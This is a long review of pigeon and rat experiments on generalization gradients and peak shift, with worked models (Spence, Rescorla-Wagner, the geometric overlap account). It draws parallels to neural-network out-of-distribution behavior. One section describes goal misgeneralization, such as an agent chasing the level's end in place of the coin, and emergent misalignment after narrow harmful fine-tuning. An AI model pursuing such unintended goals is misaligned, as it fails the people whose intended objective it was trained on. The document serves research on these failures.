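# Stimulus generalization gradients and peak shift as models of how trained behavior extends out of distribution

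## What the animal experiments found and what they are asked to explain

An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus tends to respond to similar stimuli too, which is called stimulus generalization. A pigeon that earns grain by pecking at a green light will also peck at a slightly yellower green, usually less often, even though pecking at that color has never earned it food. Psychologists and ethologists (biologists who study animal behavior, often in the wild) have measured this effect for about a century, and they know well how responding varies with the stimulus in a few simple laboratory set-ups.

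The animal measurements bear on how any system that learns from examples behaves when it meets something new. It might behave exactly as it did in training, respond more weakly, or stop responding. It might also respond more strongly to the new thing than to anything in its training, which is surprising but does appear in the data. Developers of artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers to fit examples, face the same question whenever they release a network into situations its training did not cover. The animal work offers some well-measured curves, a fair amount of knowledge about what changes their shape, and several competing explanations for them.

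### One trained color

In 1956, the psychologists Guttman and Kalish ran the experiment that set the pattern for later ones. They put hungry pigeons in a chamber with a small disk on the wall, called the key, which they could light from behind with a single wavelength. They lit it at 550 nanometers (nm), a yellowish green. Grain became available after unpredictable waits, and the bird's next peck at the lit key delivered it. A pigeon on such a schedule pecks at a steady rate, because any peck might produce grain, and it keeps pecking for a long time after the food stops.

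Guttman and Kalish needed the birds to keep pecking without food, because they gave none during the test. They lit the key with 11 wavelengths between 490 and 610 nm, in random order, and counted the pecks at each. If they had fed the birds for pecking at 530 nm, they would have trained them on that wavelength, and the count would have reflected the new training. Pecking without food declines as a test goes on, so a fixed order would have favored the colors shown early.

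The birds pecked most at 550 nm and progressively less on either side. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* (2019), which compares two theories in this field, describes the result as approximately a normal distribution centered on the trained light. The response to a wavelength x is roughly R · exp(−(x − 550)² / 2w²), where R is the rate of pecking at the trained color and w sets the width of the curve. A curve like this, which shows response strength over a range of stimuli mostly absent from training, is called a generalization gradient. *Odour generalisation and detection dog training*, a 2024 review, interprets a narrow curve as a sign that the animal distinguishes the trained stimulus from similar ones, and a broad curve as a sign that it treats many similar stimuli much alike.

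Researchers have disagreed about the exact shape of the fall-off. Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958) described pecking as declining in proportion to the difference in wavelength. A straight line fits the sides of a bell curve but not its top, where the response barely drops for the first few nanometers, or its tails, where it levels out near zero. Other researchers have often proposed an exponential curve, which comes to a sharp point at the trained stimulus. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed data from psychology and ethology and found that bell curves fit better when changing the stimulus redistributes stimulation across the sense organ without changing the total, as a change of color does.

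A pigeon trained on a single color responds most strongly to that color. It responds to other colors in the same way, but more weakly the further they are from the trained one.

### A second light that never pays

Three years later Hanson published an experiment in which this last rule failed. He again rewarded pecking at 550 nm, but added a second wavelength at which pecking earned nothing. The rewarded stimulus is usually called S+ and the unrewarded one S−. Hanson divided 24 pigeons into four groups, with S− at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm. These groups went through discrimination training, in which the learner comes to respond to S+ and not to S−. A control group had single-stimulus training, with S+ alone. Hanson then tested the birds without food, as Guttman and Kalish had done, this time on 13 wavelengths.

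The control birds produced the familiar bell-shaped curve, which peaked at 550 nm. In all four discrimination groups, the average curve peaked at 540 nm, according to Gray (1970), *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training*, a master's thesis that reviews Hanson's results. Twenty-one of the 24 birds showed the displacement individually. In this effect, called peak shift, the strongest response after discrimination training is to a stimulus beyond S+, on the side away from S−. No bird in these groups had earned any grain at 540 nm.

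The displacement is small and local. Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, point out that the birds trained with S− at 560 nm strongly preferred 540 nm to 550 nm but pecked much less at 530 nm and below. If they had simply learned that shorter wavelengths are rewarded, they should have pecked at 530 nm at least as much as at 540 nm.

Accounts of the experiment disagree on whether the displacement grew as S− moved closer to S+, which matters to theorists. Hanson reported that it did, and *A step to the left and a jump to the right* repeats this, as does *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist's attempt to derive generalization from the responses of sensory cells. Gray looked at the group averages and found the highest point in the same place each time. Both readings could be right, because the test lights did not include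 555 nm and were spaced too widely to show that one group's true peak lay at, say, 543 nm and another's at 538 nm. But evidence for a graded shift would then need a finer measure than the position of the highest test light, and Hanson's data support the shift itself more firmly than its growth.

The discrimination groups also pecked more at their displaced peaks than the control birds pecked at 550 nm. This was hard to reconcile with the theory Hanson had set out to test, Spence's 1937 proposal that the tendency to avoid S− subtracts from the tendency to approach S+. Subtraction can shift a curve's peak but not raise it. Hanson had also predicted from the theory that the peaks would get lower as S− came closer to S+, but they did not.

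The extra height of the shifted peak probably has a different cause from its displacement. In *Stimulus Control and Performance*, Staddon describes an experiment that Reynolds published in 1961. The key alternated between red and green every 60 seconds, and pecking was rewarded equally in both colors. When rewards stopped for one color, pecking at the other rose substantially, though its reward rate had not changed. Psychologists call this behavioral contrast. Staddon explains it by competition for time. A hungry pigeon divides its time between food-related activity and everything else, such as pacing. Once one color signals no food, the pigeon can pace then, so pacing competes less with pecking during the rewarded color. The effect is much larger in pigeons pecking keys than in rats pressing levers.

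Gray's own pigeons show that the two effects come apart, since they pecked more at S+ after discrimination training and yet not one of them shifted its peak. This is worth bearing in mind for any comparison with networks. A network has no afternoon to divide between pecking and pacing, so if Staddon is right about the cause, the extra height might have no counterpart in machine learning even if the displacement does. (That is an inference; Staddon is writing about animals only.)

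Peak shift has a mirror image at the low end of the curve, where pecking is lowest beyond S−, on the side away from S+. This trough is normally hidden because birds peck so little around S− that the rate has no room to fall further. In a 1965 experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist reproduce in their geometric account, Guttman first rewarded six pigeons for pecking at 19 wavelengths between 510 and 600 nm, which raised their pecking along the whole range. He then trained them on 550 against 560 nm, and their pecking was now lowest beyond S−. The very low rates near S− still make the result a little less clear, but the trough is displaced, and a theory that explains the peak ought to explain the trough as well.

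### How widely the findings hold

Both findings hold across many species and kinds of stimuli. In their 2003 review, Ghirlanda and Enquist found that patterns of generalization hardly depend on the animal group (with evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans), the sense involved, whether the animal is feeding, drinking or finding its way, or whether it learned or inherited the reaction. For peak shift, *A step to the left and a jump to the right* lists chickens, goldfish, guinea pigs, horses, monkeys, pigeons, rats and people, and stimuli ranging from colors and line angles to places and human faces. Gray also reports it for tones in rats. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, found a faint peak shift in bumblebees. After learning to choose one color over another from a series running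 from green to blue, the bees visited the rewarded color and its neighbor on the side away from S− about equally often.

A list of successes can mislead, though, because failures generally went unreported. Gray noted early on that nobody could therefore tell how many attempts had been made for each published shift. In his own attempt, S+ was a vertical line and S− was a line tilted 30, 45 or 60 degrees from vertical, with five birds for each angle. Three earlier studies with tilted lines had found no shift, and a colleague suspected that the birds had first needed training with S+ alone. Gray gave his birds that training and tested them on 12 tilts. None of the 15 birds shifted, although two other laboratories had obtained the effect with tilted lines a few years before.

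Whether a peak shift appears depends on the details of training. If S− differs from S+ in some respect other than the one tested, such as being a dark key, the curve stays symmetrical with its top at S+. Terrace found in 1964 that pigeons that made almost no errors in training showed no peak shift. He introduced S− for two seconds at a time and gradually lengthened its appearances, so the birds hardly ever pecked at it. Two years later he found that the effect faded with long practice. All four of his birds showed it after 30 sessions of discrimination training, two after 45 sessions, and only one after 60. Honig found no shift when he presented S+ and S− side by side instead of one after the other. Yarczower and colleagues found none when they arranged the rewards so that the birds pecked at both stimuli equally fast. When they later equalized how often the two stimuli brought food and let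 the rates of pecking differ, the shift came back. These results suggest that what the birds did during training mattered more than how often each stimulus brought food.

Peak shift also disappears when S− stimuli are placed symmetrically around S+. *When time matters*, a 2026 study of conditioning, used one S− on each side of S+ and so expected no shift. A theory of opposing tendencies predicts this because the effects of the two S− stimuli cancel. A rule-based explanation also predicts no shift, because no simple rule of the form "more than this" separates S+ from stimuli on both sides of it. The design is therefore a useful check but a poor way to tell the theories apart.

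A satisfactory theory of generalization must also explain gradients shaped differently from Hanson's. On intensity dimensions such as loudness and brightness, where the total amount of stimulation grows along the range, responding often keeps rising past S+ where a color gradient would turn down. When Spetch and Cheng (1998) trained pigeons on durations, the birds pecked at a high rate after every duration closer to S+ than to S− and at a low rate after the rest, which produced a step with no displaced peak. The results from people are the hardest to explain. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, describe peak shift as easy to find in animals but elusive in humans, who tend to respond most accurately at the far ends of the range, where the stimuli least resemble those they saw in training.

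### Terms from machine learning

The same questions can be asked about neural networks. An input is out of distribution if it differs systematically from the model's training data, so a 530 nm light is out of distribution for a pigeon trained only on 550 nm light. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an existing model to imitate example responses. Preference tuning further trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, teaching it to favor the response marked as chosen over the one marked as rejected. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

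SFT can be compared to Hanson's single-stimulus training because it supplies examples of what to do, and preference tuning to his discrimination training because it adds examples of what to avoid. This comparison is inferred from the procedures, and it is weaker because Hanson varied the stimulus and kept the response, a peck, the same, whereas preference tuning keeps the prompt the same and varies the response. Experiments are needed to determine whether a contrast between two outputs affects a network the way a contrast between two lights affects a pigeon.

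The other two terms name ways training goes wrong. Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, although its training reward was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, a game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end still ran to that end when the coin was elsewhere. The researchers distinguish such cases from capability failures, in which a system out of distribution does nothing sensible. Under their formal definition, the system earns little of the intended reward in the new environment, and its behavior there looks more like that of an agent pursuing some reward than that of a device with no goal. The failure can arise only if training is varied enough to produce robust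 skills and some substitute goal correlates with the intended one during training but diverges from it afterwards.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It resembles a very wide generalization gradient, because behavior trained on a few cases appears in situations quite unlike them. Goal misgeneralization is harder to describe this way, because the problem is which feature of the situation came to control the behavior. Psychologists call this stimulus control, and the width of a gradient captures only part of it. Neither description is standard among researchers who study these failures, and no one appears to have applied peak shift by name to goal misgeneralization.

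### Three explanations, and where they part

The oldest explanation of peak shift is summed similarity, and Spence's theory is one version of it. Each training example produces a response tendency, positive around S+ and negative around S−, that spreads to similar stimuli and weakens with distance. The response to a new stimulus is the sum of these tendencies. If S− is close enough to S+, it reduces the response at S+ more than the response to stimuli slightly farther from S−, so the peak moves away from S−.

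Another explanation is that animals learn a direction. Ghirlanda and Enquist describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each of many receptor cells, which makes it a point in a space with one dimension per cell. After training on S+ and S−, the response keeps growing in the direction from S− to S+, with no built-in limit. Sounds of increasing loudness lie close to a straight line in this space. A series of wavelengths follows a curve because each receptor responds best to one wavelength and less to those on either side. On this view, the curve is why Hanson's birds pecked less at 530 nm.

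The remaining candidate explanation is that the learner infers a rule or category that separates S+ from S− (bluer, longer, a member of this class) and applies it wherever it seems to fit, with little regard for similarity to the training examples. People who can state the rule behave much like this. A group's average curve can still have a displaced peak under this account if some people follow a rule while others respond by similarity.

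All three accounts can produce a shifted peak close to the training examples, so finding one in a network would not do much to show which account is right. Their predictions differ farther from the training examples. With summed similarity, a trained behavior should fade as inputs move away from the training data, but this prediction depends on whether distance means how different two inputs are in their wording or pixels, or how far apart they lie in the network's internal activations (their representational distance). With a learned direction, training on contrasts should make the behavior keep growing stronger beyond the trained examples. With an inferred rule, the behavior should hold steady wherever the rule applies, even across contexts that have little else in common, and stop where the category ends. Hanson's 530 nm light is the kind of test that can distinguish these accounts. The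 equivalent test for a network is to train it on a contrast, move well beyond the favored example on the side away from the rejected one, and measure whether the response has dropped, grown or stayed the same. The pigeon experiments did not address whether the shape of a response curve reveals anything about a system's goals, and this test would leave that question open too.

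## The view that responses are summed from trained examples by similarity

The American psychologist Kenneth Spence set out his theory of discrimination learning in 1936 and 1937, some twenty years before Hanson trained his pigeons. He proposed that each reward builds up a tendency to respond to the stimulus then present (excitation), each unrewarded response builds up a tendency not to respond (inhibition), and both tendencies spread to similar stimuli. The response to any stimulus, old or new, is excitation minus inhibition. Spence thought this simple process was enough to explain how animals solve discriminations, whereas several of his contemporaries held that an animal tries out guesses about which stimulus is rewarded until one works.

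### Working the example

Take S+ at 550 nm and S− at 560 nm, as for one of Hanson's groups. Suppose that both tendencies form bell curves (Gaussians) with a standard deviation of 15 nm, and that inhibition reaches half the height of excitation. The response to a light of wavelength x is then

R(x) = exp(−(x − 550)² / 450) − 0.5 · exp(−(x − 560)² / 450)

where 450 is twice the square of 15. At S+ itself excitation is 1.00 and inhibition is 0.40, which leaves 0.60. At 545 nm excitation has slipped only to 0.95, but inhibition has dropped to 0.30, which leaves 0.64. The exact top of the net curve is at 545.2 nm. By 530 nm excitation has fallen off too, and the net response is 0.34.

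The shift happens because a bell curve is level at its top. A small move from S+ in the direction away from S− barely reduces excitation, but it reduces inhibition more because S+ sits on the slope of the inhibitory curve, so the net response rises. Any inhibition that reaches S+ should therefore shift the peak at least slightly. The theory depends on the exact shape of the curves. If both fell off exponentially at the same rate, each with a sharp point at its own stimulus, excitation would drop faster than inhibition on the far side of S+, and the peak would stay at exactly 550 nm.

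The table gives the calculated peak, with its height in brackets, for each of Hanson's four S− lights. A height of 1 equals the response to S+ after training on S+ alone.

| S− | Inhibition half as high as excitation | Inhibition as high as excitation |
|---|---|---|
| 555 nm | 546.2 nm (0.55) | 537.4 nm (0.20) |
| 560 nm | 545.2 nm (0.64) | 539.7 nm (0.39) |
| 570 nm | 546.5 nm (0.83) | 543.8 nm (0.70) |
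| 590 nm | 549.5 nm (0.99) | 549.0 nm (0.97) |

The peak always moves away from S−, and it moves further when inhibition is stronger. It also moves further as S− approaches S+, with one exception. When inhibition is half the height of excitation, the shift shrinks as S− goes from 560 to 555 nm, because subtracting two curves with nearly the same center leaves roughly a smaller copy of the excitatory one. But with inhibition that weak, a bird would still peck at the 560 nm S− at 30% of the full rate, so it would hardly have learned the discrimination. To bring responding at S− down to zero, inhibition must reach 80% of the height of excitation when S− is at 560 nm and 95% when it is at 555 nm. A bird that has mastered the task should therefore show a larger shift the closer the two lights are.

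Hanson's four groups all responded most at 540 nm. With curves of equal height, the calculated response is higher at 540 nm than at 550 nm for the three nearer S− lights. For S− at 590 nm, however, the formula gives 0.97 at 550 nm and 0.80 at 540 nm. Matching that group would require curves about 50% wider. Because the 15 nm width is only illustrative, this mismatch does not refute the model, but it does show that the predicted peak depends heavily on the assumed width.

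### Measuring the two curves separately

A theorist who can freely choose the height and width of both the excitation and inhibition curves can fit many different results. A better test is to measure each curve in different animals and then check whether the difference between the curves predicts how another group behaves.

Inhibition can be measured. Staddon's *Stimulus Control and Performance* describes an experiment by Honig and colleagues (1963) in which pigeons earned food by pecking at a blank key and earned nothing when the key showed a vertical line. When tested with lines at different angles, they pecked least at the vertical line and more as the line tilted away from it. This produced an upside-down generalization gradient, somewhat shallower than the ordinary one from birds rewarded for pecking at the vertical line.

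In the late 1960s, Hearst combined separately measured excitatory and inhibitory curves from pigeons working for food, and the results generally agreed with Spence. Klein (1973), in *Excitation, Inhibition, and Discrimination Learning in a Free-Operant Avoidance Situation*, repeated the design with electric shocks. Each of 12 pigeons could postpone the next shock by 20 seconds by pressing a treadle. Four birds learned that shocks threatened during a 1,000 Hz tone but not during white noise, and their responses to seven test tones gave the excitatory curve. Four others learned that shocks threatened during the noise but not during a 1,500 Hz tone, which gave the inhibitory curve. The last four learned to tell the 1,000 Hz tone (S+) from the 1,500 Hz tone (S−). Subtracting the inhibitory curve from the excitatory one predicted that 54% of these birds' responding would lie on the side of S+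 away from S−, and the measured figure was 58%. Four of the seven points on the predicted curve matched the measured ones almost exactly.

That is decent support, but the match is to a lopsided curve rather than a displaced peak. The group's highest response stayed at 1,000 Hz, and only one bird clearly shifted its peak. Klein also had to decide where zero lay on the inhibitory curve, since the rate of treadle-pressing does not directly measure the amount of inhibition. Following Hearst, he put zero at the highest rate the birds reached.

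The summation model fits insects less well. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, researchers fitted a bell curve to the responses of ants trained on one rewarded odor, then added an inhibitory curve to try to explain the responses of ants trained on two odors. The sum only partly explained the data and left large errors. The researchers had fixed both curves at the same height, so a version with adjustable inhibition might have done better.

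### Where the inhibition comes from

In Spence's model, inhibition comes from unrewarded responding, so an animal that never responds to S− should have no inhibition to subtract. In Terrace's 1964 experiment, pigeons that learned with almost no pecks at S− showed no peak shift, as this predicts. Staddon adds that Terrace's birds turned away from the key as soon as S+ went off. They also showed no behavioral contrast and no dip in responding around S−, though a bird that hardly pecks at any of the test stimuli cannot show much of a dip.

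Terrace interpreted his results differently, proposing that pecking without reward makes S− unpleasant to the bird and that this shifts the peak away from S−. Grusec tested the idea in 1968 by giving pigeons shocks during S− regardless of what they did. The shocks also shifted the peak, so errors are not the only way to produce whatever causes the shift.

Klein's results are hard to explain by unpleasantness alone. For Klein's birds, S− signaled a rest from shocks, and animals in several earlier experiments had worked to produce such a signal. The birds' responding still shifted away from S−. Klein concluded that S− need not be unpleasant and only has to push behavior in the opposite direction from S+. Responding shifted the same way in Grusec's experiment, which made S− more unpleasant. Together, the results favor Spence's version, which makes no assumption about how the animal feels about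 either stimulus.

### Distance and practice

An experiment with sounds provides good evidence, firmer than Hanson's data, that the shift grows as S− nears S+, as the theory requires. Weinberg (1973) first rewarded rats for responding while they heard 14 clicks per second, then added an unrewarded stimulus of 18, 36 or 72 clicks per second, or silence. The shift was larger the closer the unrewarded rate was to 14, under both of the initial reward schedules tested. The distance between the stimuli did not affect behavioral contrast, which some rats did not show at all.

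Researchers have not agreed on whether the shift survives long practice. Terrace's birds lost it one by one in his 1966 experiment, and he proposed that S− had become less unpleasant to them. *Contrast and Stimulus Generalization Following Prolonged Discrimination Training* (Hearst, 1971) reports that after 64 sessions pigeons still responded to S+ at a high rate, and the curves around both S+ and S− were as steep as they usually are after much shorter training. This suggests that the inhibition thought to cause the shift persists, but it is less informative about the shift itself. According to a summary by the Behaviorist Book Club, a website that digests behavioral research, Dukhayyil and colleagues found in 1973 that some heavily trained birds shifted and others did not, and the length of the extra training did not predict which. That summary is weak evidence, but so is Terrace's experiment,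 which used only four birds.

Spence's theory can explain how the shift disappears while inhibition remains if the excitatory and inhibitory curves both narrow with practice. If the standard deviation in the worked example falls from 15 to 7.5 nm, the shift drops from 4.8 to 1.8 nm, too little for most experiments to detect. Farthing and Hearst suggested in 1968 that longer training makes control by S+ and S− more specific. But Hearst's curves after 64 sessions were no steeper than usual, so this explanation is possible but not well supported.

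### Peaks that move toward S−

The theory rules out a peak displaced toward S−. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* reviews two reports of this result, both in people. Thomas and colleagues (1991) used 11 lights of increasing brightness, with the second as S+ and the fourth as S−. The theory predicted that the peak would move below the second light, but it moved up, toward the fourth. Bizo and McMahon (2007) found the same result using a red square shown for different lengths of time.

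Thomas's explanation is adaptation-level theory, in which people learn where S+ lies relative to the average of everything they have experienced, for example "a bit below average". When the test includes a series of brighter lights, the average rises, and the stimulus that is a bit below average is now a brighter one. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the shift but tends to overestimate its size.

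The same paper reports a new test in which 24 students had to recognize a target duration in a series of 11. When S+ was the tenth duration and S− the eighth, the average position of their responses was 9.1, on the S− side of the target. This average is not strong evidence that the peak moved, because the series ended one step beyond S+. The average would fall below 10 even if the students had responded most to the tenth duration and equally to its neighbors. The two earlier experiments used the mirror image of this range, with only one stimulus below S+, so the same doubt applies to them if their reported peaks were also averages. All of these results come from people rather than animals. If the peaks themselves moved, summed similarity is not a complete explanation, at least where people judge stimuli against a remembered average.

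### Too low a peak

In the worked example, discrimination training moves the peak to 545.2 nm but lowers it to 0.64 of the response to S+ after training on S+ alone. Hanson's birds instead had displaced peaks higher than the control birds' peak, and no choice of width removes this mismatch.

One reply is that the extra height comes from a separate process, behavioral contrast, which raises the whole curve and leaves its peak where subtraction put it. Contrast and peak shift can occur separately, as in Weinberg's rats and in Klein's pigeons, whose responding shifted without any clear contrast. Staddon tried to explain both with a single model, in which S+ encourages pecking, S− encourages other activities such as pacing, and each activity takes time from the other. Solving his two equations gives a weighted difference of two bell curves, the same form as Spence's, and it is taller than the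 curves that went into it. The extra height comes from dividing by a number below 1 that reflects how strongly the activities suppress each other. But the same division applies to birds trained on S+ alone. To explain why discrimination-trained birds respond more than these birds, Staddon needs the other part of his account, in which pacing moves into the S− periods and competes less with pecking during S+.

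Contrast is not understood well enough to settle the matter. In *A Theory of Behavioral Contrast*, Killeen compares it to action at a distance, because events at one time strongly affect behavior at another and the mechanism is seldom discussed.

The other reply changes how the two curves arise. Spence assumed that a reward strengthens the response to each stimulus present by an amount that does not depend on the other stimuli. Wagner and colleagues showed in 1968 that this is wrong. They always presented a stimulus X together with either A or B. For one group of animals, food always followed A with X and never followed B with X. For another, food followed each pair half the time. X was paired with food equally often in both groups, but the second group responded more to X alone. Animals evidently learned less about X when A was a reliable signal, which suggests that stimuli compete for a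 limited amount of learning.

Rescorla and Wagner turned this into an equation in 1972. Wills and McLaren (1997), in *Generalization in Human Category Learning*, write it as

Δw = α · β · (λ − Σw)

Here Δw is the change in a stimulus's strength on one trial, α and β set the speed of learning, λ is the strength that the outcome can support (zero if there is no reward), and Σw is the summed strength of every stimulus present. The term in brackets is the error, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. Learning stops when the error is zero. Wills and McLaren point out that the rule is in many ways equivalent to the delta rule used to train simple neural networks.

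The equation explains why discrimination training sharpens gradients as well as shifting them. If a pigeon earns food for pecking at a white line on a green key, the line and background always appear together, so each gains half the strength, and tilting the line changes only half of what controls the pecking. If the green key also appears alone without food, the background loses its strength and the line controls the pecking. Newman and Baron (1965) found that pigeons had an almost flat gradient for tilt until training included the unrewarded background. Wills and McLaren found a similar sharpening in people who learned to sort patterns of 12 symbols. Near the trained category, the curve was more than twice as steep for people who had seen examples of two categories as for those who had seen only one. Another prediction of the simple equation failed, and Wills and McLaren had to add a decision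 mechanism.

In 1975 Blough applied the error-correction rule to a range of stimuli. In his model each wavelength activates many overlapping elements, most strongly the ones tuned close to it, and the rule adjusts the strength of every active element. Inhibition grows until the learner stops expecting food at S−, so the modeler doesn't have to set its height by hand.

In the worked example, the overlap between two lights is still a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 nm, but training now continues until the response is exactly 1 at 550 nm (S+) and 0 at 560 nm (S−). Inhibition from S− reaches S+, so excitation must rise to 2.79 to keep the response there at 1, while inhibition settles at 2.23. Just beyond S+, on the side away from S−, there is less inhibition and the response exceeds 1. It peaks at 541.9 nm with a height of 1.33, whereas training on S+ alone would give a peak of 1 at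 550 nm. The calculated peak rises as the task gets harder, from 1.00 with S− at 590 nm to 1.03 at 570 nm and 2.18 at 555 nm. In Spence's version the peak gets lower instead, a result Hanson looked for and did not find.

According to Livesey and McLaren, combining Spence's gradients with learning from prediction error fits animal data very accurately in a variety of situations, and Lee and Livesey also call the precision of such models impressive. The combined model predicts that the response at S+ will end up no higher than after training on S+ alone. Gray's birds pecked more at S+ without showing a peak shift, so learning from prediction error does not fully explain contrast. With a 15 nm overlap, the model also fails to produce a shift when S− is at 590 nm.

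Terrace's errorless birds, which showed no peak shift, are another difficulty. If the rule adjusts the strengths until the response is right at both lights, the final strengths are the same however few wrong pecks the bird made, so the peak should shift. The most likely explanation is that the birds never learned about the color of S−. If they turned away whenever S+ went off, as Staddon describes, the rule would have had no error to correct.

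### The same sum in machine learning

Machine learning has a family of techniques, called kernel methods, that make predictions in this form. A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, and after training the prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = a₁ · K(x, x₁) + a₂ · K(x, x₂) + … + aₙ · K(x, xₙ)

with one term for each training example and a weight, positive or negative, on each. Spence's theory is the case with two examples, a bell-shaped kernel, and weights of 1 and −0.5 chosen by hand. The error-correcting version finds the weights from the data, and in the example above it finds 2.79 and −2.23.

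A model like Blough's fits this view exactly. Its kernel, or measure of similarity, is the overlap between the elements that two stimuli activate. Error correction that starts from zero only adds or subtracts the activation patterns of stimuli the learner has met, so the final response to any stimulus is a weighted sum of its similarities to them. The psychologist's question of how wide a gradient is therefore corresponds to the engineer's question of which kernel to use. For a neural network, researchers have to look for the answer in the model's activations.

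The choice of kernel determines what happens far from training. With a bell-shaped kernel, every term shrinks with distance, so any trained response fades to nothing, however large the weights. The linear kernel instead treats the two inputs as lists of numbers, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. With equal and opposite weights on S+ and S−, the sum then reduces to f(x) = x · (S+ − S−), which keeps growing as x moves in the direction from S− to S+. This is still a similarity-weighted sum over the training examples, but it has no peak. Spence's theory predicts a peak only because he assumed that similarity decreases with distance.

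## The view that training teaches a direction along which responses keep growing

The linear kernel is also a theory of how animals respond, which Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed in 1999 in their geometric account of stimulus control. They had to decide what the numbers describing a stimulus represent. Blough's model used hypothetical overlapping elements, which he regretted. Ghirlanda and Enquist instead used the receptor cells of the sense organs, whose responses physiologists can measure.

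### Overlap between patterns of activity

In their model, every receptor produces a number between 0 (silent) and 1 (fully active), and a stimulus is the list of these numbers. The overlap of two stimuli a and b is

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

and the response to a stimulus s depends on the index

d(s) = s · S+ − s · S−

A larger index means a stronger response. The index only ranks stimuli and does not give a number of pecks.

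Animals often respond more strongly to a louder or brighter version of S+ than to S+ itself. If responding depended only on distance from S+, any change to S+ should weaken the response of an animal with no other relevant training. Overlap could explain the stronger response, because a stimulus that drives the same receptors harder can overlap with S+ more than S+ overlaps with itself, even though it can't be more similar to S+ than S+ is.

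Consider a sense organ with two receptors, A and B, where S− produces the activities (0.2, 0.5) and S+ produces (0.5, 0.5).

| Stimulus (A, B) | Overlap with S+ | Overlap with S− | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5), S− | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| (0.5, 0.5), S+ | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| (0.8, 0.5), new | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| (1.0, 0.5), new | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Receptor B responds equally to both training stimuli, so its contribution cancels and the index is 0.3 times the activity of receptor A. The stimulus (0.8, 0.5) therefore has a higher index than S+, even though the animal has never encountered it and it is as far from S+ as S− is.

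The same thing happens with any number of receptors. Every stimulus on the straight line through the two training stimuli has the form s(x) = S− + x · (S+ − S−). Setting x to 0 gives S−, setting it to 1 gives S+, and setting it to 2 gives a stimulus as far beyond S+ as S+ is from S−. Putting this into the index gives

d(s(x)) = x · |S+ − S−|² + S− · (S+ − S−)

where |S+ − S−|² is the squared distance between the training stimuli. That distance is positive unless the two are identical, so the index rises at a constant rate as x grows. In the two-receptor example it is 0.09x + 0.06. Nothing special happens at S+, and the rise ends only when a receptor reaches full activity. In the other direction the index drops below its value at S−, so the model also predicts the trough beyond S−.

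### Loudness and color

Sounds of increasing loudness lie close to a straight line in this space because a louder sound mostly raises activity in the same cells. Ghirlanda and Enquist reproduce data from Huff and colleagues (1975), who used noise at 78 and 87 decibels and rewarded some rats for responding to the louder noise and others for responding to the softer one. In both groups, responding rose in the direction from S− to S+. A distance-based theory with bell-shaped curves cannot easily explain gradients that never turn down, at least over a wide range.

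The activity patterns for colors follow a curve instead. As the wavelength changes, some cells become less active and others more active, while the total stays roughly constant. Among patterns of equal total strength, none can overlap with S+ more than S+ itself does, so the model predicts no shift after training with S+ alone. It also predicts no shift when S− is silence or white noise and the test stimuli are tones, because each overlaps about equally with every tone. Jenkins and Harrison (1960) rewarded pigeons for pecking during a 1,000 Hz tone but not during silence, and found an ordinary gradient around 1,000 Hz. The pigeons pecked no more during tones far from 1,000 Hz than during silence.

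When S− is another color, the model gives Spence's formula. If the receptors have bell-shaped tuning curves of equal width, evenly spaced along the spectrum, the overlap between two wavelengths is also a bell curve, about 1.4 times as wide as the tuning curves. The index is then one bell curve minus another of the same height. With tuning curves that have a standard deviation of 10.6 nm, the result is the same as in the earlier worked example with inhibition as high as excitation, and the peaks fall in the same places. A color gradient therefore cannot show whether an animal sums similarities or follows a direction, because both accounts predict the same curve. Their predictions differ when the total amount of stimulation changes.

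Ghirlanda and Enquist claim another advantage over Spence, but it applies only to the version of his theory without error correction. In 1957 Kalish and Guttman rewarded pigeons for pecking at two wavelengths. When these were 30 nm apart, the gradient had two peaks. When they were 10 nm apart, it had one peak between them, only slightly higher than the response to the trained lights. Adding two full-height bell curves with a standard deviation of 15 nm would predict a response midway between the close lights 89% higher than the peak response after training on one light. Ghirlanda and Enquist avoid this prediction by comparing index values only with each other, which puts the response at the midpoint about 5% above the response to the trained lights. The error-correcting version of Spence's theory also gives 5%.

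A better test of their model would use stimuli that differ in pattern but not in total intensity. They suggest two white lamps side by side. Pecking would earn food when the left lamp is bright and the right one dim, but not when the brightness is reversed. The animal should then respond most when the left lamp is even brighter and the right one even dimmer than in training. A theory that ties rising gradients to intensity alone would not predict this.

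The model has trouble explaining generalization between tilted lines. Lines at different angles through one point share only a small patch of receptors near the center, so every other line should overlap with the trained one by nearly the same amount in the eye. But animals produce smooth gradients for tilt, much like those for color. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that cells further along the visual pathway, which combine input from neighboring receptors, supply the missing overlap. That is plausible, but it loses some of the advantage of starting from cells whose behavior is already known. In *Intensity generalisation*, Ghirlanda (2002) compares several models and finds that a number of simple ones can handle both color-like and loudness-like ranges if their inputs resemble what sense organs send to the brain. The choice of inputs may therefore matter more than the choice of learning rule.

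### Supernormal stimuli

Ethologists found overshooting responses in wild animals. They called the causes supernormal stimuli, meaning artificial or extreme stimuli that draw a stronger response than the natural or trained one. Ghirlanda and Enquist describe several cases. Herring gulls offered two gray dummy eggs on the nest rim preferred the lighter one, though they did not reliably prefer a white dummy to darker ones. Tinbergen presented male grayling butterflies with paper females in different shades of gray, and the males pursued darker dummies more often. Ringed plovers preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white to their own eggs, which have dark brown speckles on light brown.

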